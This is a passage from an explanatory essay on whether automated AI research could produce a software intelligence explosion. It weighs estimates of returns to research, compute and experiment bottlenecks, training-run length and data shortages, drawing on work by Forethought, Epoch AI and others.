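It is unclear whether dependence on data would hold AI researchers back. The gains from filtering the same web pages will eventually run out, and there is no second web to draw on. But choosing data involves a lot of simple trial and error, which AI systems could take over early. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

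### Efficiency and ability

A 700-fold gain in efficiency does not mean that a model trained with the original amount of compute would be 700 times as capable.

Chess is the standard example. Over more than 30 years of computer chess, computing power and the quality of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line, according to a 2018 post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The post also describes what would happen if designing AI were like playing chess, with intelligence growing at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a long time T, intelligence would be roughly proportional to T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. In the simple growth model, E would fall towards zero, and there would be no explosion.

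This argument has the same weakness as Thorstad's, because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. On METR's task horizon, which measures the length of task a model can handle, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in ability. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. Neither scale measures how much better a model becomes at designing its successor. The chess record does not cover designing machines, so the comparison between the two remains a guess. The post's author found it very plausible but acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

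### Using a past rate to predict AI researchers

The corrections to the record have opposite effects on how likely a software intelligence explosion looks. Many estimates of the return to research are based on efficiency tripling each year. If the true figure is tenfold and the record of research effort stays the same, the return roughly doubles, and an explosion looks more likely. But if much of the past gain came from growing compute, those estimates overstate how much research contributed. Anson Ho thinks the second correction matters more. After working through the evidence, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though he still gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

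Tillman is less sure whether scale dependence should raise or lower forecasts of algorithmic progress. It lowers the past rate of progress at constant compute, and so lowers any forecast that assumes the future will resemble the past. But it also weakens that assumption, because AI researchers would start with far more compute than anyone had in 2017. They might find algorithms that were useless at smaller scales, or they might find nothing as good as the Transformer. We can't determine which from measurements made at small scales.

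Even a perfectly accurate rate would not settle the main question because, as with Moore's law, steady gains could come from easy discoveries or from harder ones that required a growing research effort.

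## Whether discoveries get harder faster than AI researchers multiply

Economists compare how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows to find out whether it improved because discoveries were easy or because more and more people worked on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole. In nearly every case, research effort rose sharply while growth stayed level or fell.

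Chips are their best-known example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) measured research effort as the total research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. By that measure, effort grew 6.8 percent a year, which amounts to the 18-fold rise that Thorstad cited against Bostrom.

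That implies a high return to research, although it sounds bad for self-improving AI. Research effort doubled about every ten years, while chip density doubled five times a decade, so r was about 5. If the number of researchers had doubled every time chip density did, effort would have grown five times as fast as steady progress required.

The same calculation gives an r of only about 0.3 for the whole US economy, and 0.14 to 0.4 for the four crops in the study, counting only research on better seeds. Diminishing returns were much milder in chips than elsewhere, but research productivity there still fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers. The relevant value for AI is the r for software.

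### Reading r from two growth rates

The usual model of research, from the economist Charles Jones, is a single equation:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort per year and θ is a constant. β determines how quickly improvements get harder as A rises, and λ determines how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. Growth stays steady only if I^λ rises as fast as A^β. That means λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

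r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

The growth rates have to be in doublings per year, or in logarithms. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so if efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1.6 ÷ 1.6, or 1. That is exactly the threshold, and a modest error in either number moves r to the other side:

| Yearly growth in research effort | r if efficiency triples each year | r if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
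|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 2.4-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 |

It is often unclear whose effort to count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess programs, where one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts near zero and grows much faster than the broad one, which makes r look lower.

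The estimate of r for chips depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort, which puts r at about 5. Counting only Intel, which did just 0.4 percent of the chip industry's research in 1971, they found a 347-fold rise, which would lower r to 2.6. Their most conservative count, an 8-fold rise, would raise r to about 7. The value for chips stays well above the threshold whichever count is used, but the value for AI software may not.

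### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The ranges are 90 percent intervals, except for chess, where they reported a standard error.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Tests of new versions |
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Authors of published papers |
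| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Authors of published papers |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Authors of published papers |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Authors of published papers |

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. But these data measure effort by the number of tests computers completed each day, so the estimate is closer to a return on experiments than a return on thinking.

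The chess data also show that simple division can badly misestimate r. Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by its testing growth of 23 percent gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the full statistical model. Division works when growth has settled into a steady state. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent. The rest of Stockfish's growth presumably came from easy early gains and from a jump in 2020, when programmers added a neural network.

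For each of the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They started from a very broad guess, with r most likely between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on that single number. This narrows the range a lot, but it can't show whether the equation fits. The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, also has the weakest support, because they inferred the two-year doubling time from another paper's remark that algorithms had helped at least as much as hardware.

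In Forethought's report, Eth and Davidson start from the same image recognition figure as Davidson and Houlden, 1.4, and adjust it in a similar but simpler way. They allow up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stay fixed. All three factors are judgements, and the final range includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

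### When staff and compute grow together

The last adjustment is necessary because AI companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time. Suppose that staff, experimental compute and efficiency have all tripled every year. The return to staff and compute together is then 1. The return to staff alone could be 0.9, with compute contributing little, or 0.1, with compute contributing nearly everything. The historical data would be the same in both cases, but if the number of AI researchers kept growing and the number of chips did not, efficiency would grow much faster in the first case.

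Separating the two requires periods when one grew and the other didn't, or companies that had much more of one than the other. A longer record of everything growing together would help little. Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of data on US productivity and research effort, but the two rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't even rule out statistically that research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes it had none, but the whole-economy estimate still relies on assuming that this measure of effort drives growth.

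A burst of easy discoveries might also cause the growth in staff that later seems to explain them, because companies hire more people when a field looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but did not find one.

### Duplicated work

Researchers working in parallel sometimes make the same discovery or fail in the same way. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and λ measures it. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41 percent.

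Duplicated work is no reason to lower an r calculated from growth rates, because past researchers duplicated each other's work too. When Bloom and colleagues changed λ from 1 to 0.75, their estimate of how fast research productivity fell for chips dropped from 6.8 to 5.1 percent a year. β falls by a quarter, just as λ does, so λ ÷ β is still about 5. Duplication makes an acceleration slower, as it does in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, but doesn't change the threshold.

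But the past value of λ might not apply to AI. Bloom and colleagues expected more duplication when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. An AI company could expand its research workforce far faster than that by copying its AI researchers.

### Easy gains that run out

All these estimates treat progress as a single quantity. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that it also matters which discoveries are left. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

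h × e^(−aH − bA) + (1 − h) × e^(−aH)

where h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, H and A are spending on people and agents, and a and b are how fast each finds apples. More spending on agents shrinks only the first term.

As an invented example, suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the possible improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money:

| Spending | Improvements left, people only | Improvements left, agents only |
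|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 60% |
| 1 | 37% | 60% |
| 2 | 14% | 60% |

The agents start far ahead of people but then stop making progress. One agent may match one person for a while, but two agents get less done than two people. Each new generation of models gets further before it stops, so progress jumps and then returns to the human pace until the next generation. If new models come out often enough, the jumps can look like a smooth trend.

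Cunningham and Shetty collected examples from 2025 and early 2026 that fit this description. Karpathy's agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, mostly small adjustments to settings, and together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent. In a public contest to train a model to that level as fast as possible, people reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a training procedure that people invented, cut the time by 21 percent, while two patches from AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each.

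Easy discoveries can still be valuable. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important routine in the training of its Gemini models 23 percent faster. Cunningham and Shetty very loosely estimated that in March 2026, agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Newer AI models can presumably make harder discoveries, as the apple-picking model predicts.

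Agents could keep the process going without people if enough improvements are only slightly too hard for them now. If an increase in the difficulty of discoveries a model can make leads to improvements that give the next model a larger increase, progress speeds up. If the next increase is smaller, the gains keep shrinking. An r estimated from past research can't distinguish these cases, because it averages over the easy and hard discoveries that people made, and nobody has counted the improvements that remain at each level of difficulty.

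The model leaves out some things that would help the agents. A deep discovery by humans may put many new discoveries within the agents' reach, and AI also speeds up the people working on the hardest ones. The model also leaves out the agents' need for compute to run experiments, which would slow them down.

### Spurts from uneven automation

Progress can also stall during rapid growth if AI makes only one of two equally costly steps cheaper. At first, cutting that step's cost by 1 percent lowers the total cost by 0.5 percent. Once the step is 100 times cheaper, another 1 percent cut lowers the total by only 0.01 percent.

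So one of the elasticities in the feedback loop has fallen by a factor of about 50. The loop's total elasticity, E, could start above 1 and end far below it, giving a real acceleration that soon dies out. Cunningham and colleagues think even a temporary acceleration would be notable. Automating the other step could start another acceleration.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the result. A very large gain in AI's productivity may therefore matter less than a small increase in the share of tasks it performs.

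*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts. It applies its measurements to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which gives an idea of how much the last human tasks could matter. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only when one uncertain parameter is in the upper half of its range. Once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending, the loop does not sustain itself at all.

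### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

In a model with a single r, a better researcher is equivalent to some number of worse ones. Taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress.

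In this model, efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already perform. An AI that writes the same code with half the compute has become more efficient. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. It rises if AI becomes able to choose which experiment to run, which previously only people could do.

A software intelligence explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, vast numbers of cheap AI workers end up waiting for the people who do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. The two conditions are:

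efficiency growth ÷ research effort growth > 1

rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × research effort growth) > 1

σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The less one task can make up for another, the faster the human-only share has to shrink. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 for the efficiency condition, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists a higher estimate of 1.89 for language models, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

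The capability estimate combines METR's task horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. By this calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. The rate of efficiency growth mattered most. In the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, none produced an explosion, while 85 percent did in the fifth where it grew fastest.

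That rate averages four widely differing estimates. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives a return of about 1.4 from the falling price of using models, 1.15 from pretraining, 1.07 from image recognition, and only 0.1 from the algorithmic gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that did not depend on scale. The lowest figure may be the most relevant to a company whose training compute has stopped growing, but it comes from training, and the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs finished models.

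The capability estimate could easily be too high. It relies on 96 tasks, and a system that can finish a long programming task may still be bad at choosing a research direction. But in the model, AI never automates all research, and superhuman judgement counts only as a gain in efficiency, so the model may leave out some routes to an explosion.

Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute. Eth and Davidson halve their efficiency return to allow for fixed hardware. Halving Tadepalli's in the same way would lower it from 1.07 to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

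## Whether more thinking can replace experiments, training runs and data

If an AI company automated its research overnight, it could do far more thinking than before but would have no more chips. Eth and Davidson halve the return to research to account for this, which is only a rough adjustment. A better adjustment would depend on how well careful thought can make up for experiments that the company doesn't have the chips to run.

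More thinking can replace some experiments, training runs and data. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis among the possible savings. It is less clear whether many small experiments could replace a large one, because some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale.

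### What companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024. The estimate relies on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, plus $1 billion as that year's share of a research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion, then separately estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million. Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI expected the total to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

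The pattern also holds at MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent only $141 million and $216 million on research and development compute over a year. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share for final training runs fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share does not.

Companies find compute for exploratory work worth buying at current prices, but the spending figures don't show what would happen if the price of thinking suddenly fell to almost nothing. The figures also include spending on work other than experiments.

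### How scarce compute could cap the pace of research

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour and α is the weight on compute. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the shortage limits the pace however much thinking the company adds.

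If K and L both equal 1 today, have equal weight, and only L grows, then a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, and Y approaches a limit of (1/2)^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, the limit is 2^5, so unlimited thinking makes research at most 32 times faster. When ρ is −1, it makes research at most twice as fast.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
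|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They took a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which puts the cap at about six. They concluded that any explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. In Forethought's 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to caps between about 2 and 100.

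Davidson thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would then matter little until a late stage. The table partly supports this. With ten times the thinking, the pace is nearly the same at both ends of that range, but with a thousand times the thinking, the pace at −0.2 is already only a third of the pace at 0.

An acceleration can also end long before the pace gets near the cap. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, 1 percent more thinking speeds research up by 0.5 percent at first, but by only 0.2 percent after thinking has grown a thousandfold. The return to thinking falls in the same proportion, and the acceleration ends when it drops below 1. If the return starts at 1.2, this happens once thinking has grown about fivefold. If it starts at 2, thinking must grow 243-fold first. So even a mild shortage of compute could stop an explosion early if the return to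 research is only just high enough to start one.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher cap

Davidson gives several reasons why factories may be a poor guide to AI research. Economists find ρ hard to measure even in manufacturing, and they usually observe the ratio of labour to capital varying only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust the caps, but it doesn't show that the true caps are higher.

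Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. Davidson cites Charles Jones's suggestion that people need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of labour and equipment, and thinks AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace a computer by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. This wouldn't help in practice, because AI thinking also runs on chips and would use far more compute than it saved. The reorganisation is more plausible, but the AIs would have to find out which new methods work, which may take experiments.

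Another difference is that the factory studies measure the effect of more workers, while an explosion would also bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best employee than if all were as good as its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If so, a cap of 5.7 looks too low. But these are only eight guesses, and the all-median company used as the baseline would be slower than any real one.

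After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking, Davidson also considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The range from −0.2 to 0 is based mainly on this judgement rather than on a measurement. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

Finally, a company may need only one route around the shortage. It could extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have models produce their own training data, then focus on whichever used compute best. This is true, but someone has to show that such a route exists. Producing training data, for example, takes a lot of compute.

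### The lesson of growth since AlexNet

The history of AI research is better evidence against the low caps than any of these arguments. A commenter on Davidson's note pointed out that experimental compute had grown roughly 100-million-fold since 2012, the year of the image recognition network AlexNet, while the number of researchers working on leading systems had grown perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

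Suppose compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, and ρ is −0.4, as in manufacturing. Compute has since outgrown labour by a factor of at least 10,000, so labour should now be extremely scarce relative to compute. Doubling experimental compute would then speed up research by only about 1.5 percent, and companies would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars a year on it, as they do, for so small a gain. The formula could still fit this spending if compute was so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing, but this seems unlikely.

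Davidson found the objection compelling against the simple formula, but less so against a version that counts experiments instead of compute. The experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest training runs. Because these runs have grown at least as fast as companies' total compute, a company can probably run no more such experiments than it could ten years ago. If so, labour has not fallen far behind the number of experiments, and a low ρ is again consistent with the history.

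Davidson argued against this version in the original note. If large experiments were essential and had become scarcer, he reasoned, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and they did not. However, part of the measured improvement came from old algorithms that became more valuable as training runs grew, and those gains could have hidden a slowdown in new discoveries.

### What Whitfill and Wu found in AI companies' spending

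Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies instead of factories. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and they looked at how companies responded. If a company minimises its costs under the CES formula, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/c)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If compute per employee then rises 100-fold, σ is 2. If it rises only about threefold, σ is about 0.5.

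The estimate used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The estimated σ was 2.58, which would make thinking a very good replacement for compute.

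They then replaced research compute, as the input, with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model takes 100 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times more. In the data, the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If compute is the input, that growing share suggests that compute replaces labour easily, because companies bought more of it as it became cheaper. But if the input is full-scale experiments, companies kept paying for them as they became more expensive, which suggests that labour is a poor substitute for them.

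This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with full-scale experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
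| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the estimates of 0.89 and 2.58 fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. They got 0.89 by treating better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could still be 1 or slightly more. If it is 0.89, the cap with equal weights is a little over 300, which would still allow a very large speed-up.

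A more serious problem with the data is that Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of full-scale experiments is constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute also weakens the evidence from the second calculation. Because that calculation adjusts for training compute, it also removes any variation in research compute. It therefore shows only that, for a given amount of training compute, staff numbers varied little with relative prices, which is very little evidence about whether researchers can do without large experiments.

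Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending shows about nine times as much going to exploration as to final runs, which is very different from the assumed ratio. This would not affect the estimate of σ if the assumed ratio were off by the same factor in every year and company, but nobody knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

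Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and a company can never run more experiments, an explosion requires improvements to get easier as software advances. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so a σ below 1 seems to nearly rule out an explosion when experiments can't increase.

But an algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a given model also halves the compute needed to experiment on it. After one doubling of efficiency, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. When both inputs grow together, how poorly one replaces the other hardly matters. The acceleration continues if the return to total research effort is above 1. A commenter raised this point about an earlier version of Whitfill and Wu's work, and they agreed that it would change their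 conditions.

A new algorithm may reduce the compute needed for thinking and for experiments by different amounts, because AIs doing research use inference compute, while many experiments are training runs. If thinking comes to need a tenth as much compute and experiments half as much, progress with a low σ will be close to what it would be if both needed half as much.

The saving also disappears if experiments have to stay near the size of the largest training runs. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and needs 10 for a convincing test, so it can run 100 tests. If it doubles the efficiency of its models, the models it tests will be better, but it can still run only 100 tests because each one takes 10 units.

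It could avoid this by working for a while on models of a fixed ability, which would take less and less compute to train. It would then have more AI researchers and more experiments, but the researchers would be no more capable. In Davidson and Houlden's estimate, the return to research rose above 1 because of gains in capability. The saving on experiments is therefore a good answer to the simplest version of the bottleneck, but only a partial one when progress depends on improving the best models.

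### Testing it directly

Without good measurements, people who model an intelligence explosion have to assume an answer. Davidson and Houlden set σ at 1. Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion from software alone by assumption.

In November 2025, Epoch AI published an article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that called for experiments instead. They first show how much progress depends on compute. Since the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency across the field had improved threefold a year. They put compute at two-thirds of research spending and assumed it contributed the same share of progress. The return to staff and compute together is then about 0.95. If σ is 1 and compute stops growing, the return falls to a third of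 that, or about 0.3. Ho's later guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year would raise it to about 0.7, which is still below the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment. The first would measure how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since done for small models. The second would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. The third would check whether algorithms that perform best in small tests also perform best in large ones. Testing this convincingly would take as much compute as a leading training run, so very few organisations could do it.

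The randomised budgets are the most direct test of σ. Someone would have to vary both inputs, as in this invented example:

| | Normal compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal research staff | 10 discoveries | 20 discoveries |
| Ten times the staff | 12 discoveries | 60 discoveries |

Compute is a bottleneck here because extra staff achieve little with normal compute but triple the result when they have enough. Compute would not be a bottleneck if they tripled the result with normal compute too.

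As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the results of this experiment among the data they hoped someone would gather. They suggest using AI agents instead of human staff to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but they would separate the effects of researchers and compute, which have always grown together.

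Two recent test environments provide some of the tools for testing whether more thinking can replace experiments, training runs and data. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a budget to divide among generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops the work when the budget runs out. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. In *TasteVal*, a researcher has 40 hours on one chip and 120 hours in total, and decides what to test while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every researcher gets the same compute, so better results come from choosing better experiments.

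These set-ups can test whether good judgement saves compute on small problems, but not whether it would reduce the need for the large experiments that are essential in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

### The time it takes to train a model

A company with plenty of chips would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. Epoch AI found that runs for leading language models had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Runs are worth lengthening only up to a point, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips.

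Suppose algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, and a company has to finish a training run by a fixed date. A run that starts T years before that date uses technology only e^(−gT) times as good as what will exist at the end. Its output is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T is 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected leading runs to reach this length around 2027.

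Faster progress would make shorter training runs worthwhile. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast as they do now, the best length by the same formula would be about a month.

A company can shorten a training run by giving up some capability. When a new algorithm halves the compute a model needs, the company can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the resulting delay. Suppose software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. The company then needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a more extreme explosion, where one doubling of software is enough to double the pace of research, the company needs two, and the delay matters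 much more.

This assumes companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Forethought also considered a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long, and software improves about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
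|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Training time delays the explosion in these calculations, sometimes threefold, but does not prevent it. The delay would be smaller if much of the progress came from fine-tuning, better tools or more efficient ways to run a model, since none of these requires a new model.

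The calculations also assume that more chips or more efficient algorithms can always shorten a run. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains why a run has a minimum length. A network has to work through its layers in order, and each multiplication takes some time, t, even on an unlimited number of chips. One pass forwards and backwards through L layers therefore takes at least 4Lt. In an invented example with 100 layers and 10 microseconds per multiplication, a million passes take a little over an hour. That is far less than today's three months, although a run with more layers or passes would take longer. Experiments face the same minimum, and the time adds up when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

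### Whether data would run short

Epoch AI projected that companies would use up the public supply of text written by people between 2026 and 2032 (O'Brien, 2024). Companies have since turned partly to practice tasks that a computer can check.

Forethought's 2026 analysis finds that the amount of data is the least serious problem. An intelligence explosion would come from algorithms that need less compute and less data for the same result, and researchers can reuse the same data across many experiments. Data quality is a greater concern. Filtering web pages, paying experts and building practice tasks from existing software all rely on what people already know. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist.

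More thinking can replace human data to some extent, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. But an AI that thinks longer to write better examples uses more compute for each one. Some estimates already put data generation at around 20 percent of companies' compute, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Replacing human data would therefore increase demand for the same chips that run experiments.

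Today's models understand the Transformer network partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and they may be worse at using it than at using the Transformer until they have generated enough examples to learn from. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax".

Forethought's main argument is that such delays lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. If successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 12, 9 and 6.8 months, and each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

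The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the handicap staying the same. If the handicap grew by a third with each doubling, every doubling in the example would take as long as the first. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from past gains in efficiency, many of which may have come from better data. If companies relied on human expertise for much of that improvement, AI systems doing research without it may make less progress for the same effort, not just face a constant delay. Forethought accepts that this would make existing forecasts, including its own, too aggressive. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of the best experts, and that the effect is probably small if progress in those areas has not slowed.

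The sceptics Transformer interviewed expect longer delays. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI companies, said that the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it produces "slop". Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argued that much of the skill in AI research exists only in people's heads. He expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, recording would take months, the first attempt would fail, and small delays would stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

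The TSMC example is about making chips, which an explosion in software alone would not have to wait for. McIntyre's experience is more relevant, but it mainly concerns the period before AI can do the research by itself. Forethought agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay the end of that period. Forethought and Reed mainly disagree about what happens afterwards, when AI systems doing the research could study their own failures and design their own practice tasks. Forethought expects these systems to find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, as people do, while Reed thinks they would probably be worst at inventing such new approaches.

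## How quickly chips can be improved, built and powered

If an AI company cannot save enough compute by thinking harder, it has to get more. How soon it could do so depends on hardware doubling times, which people often confuse with one another.

| What doubles | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 20 months |
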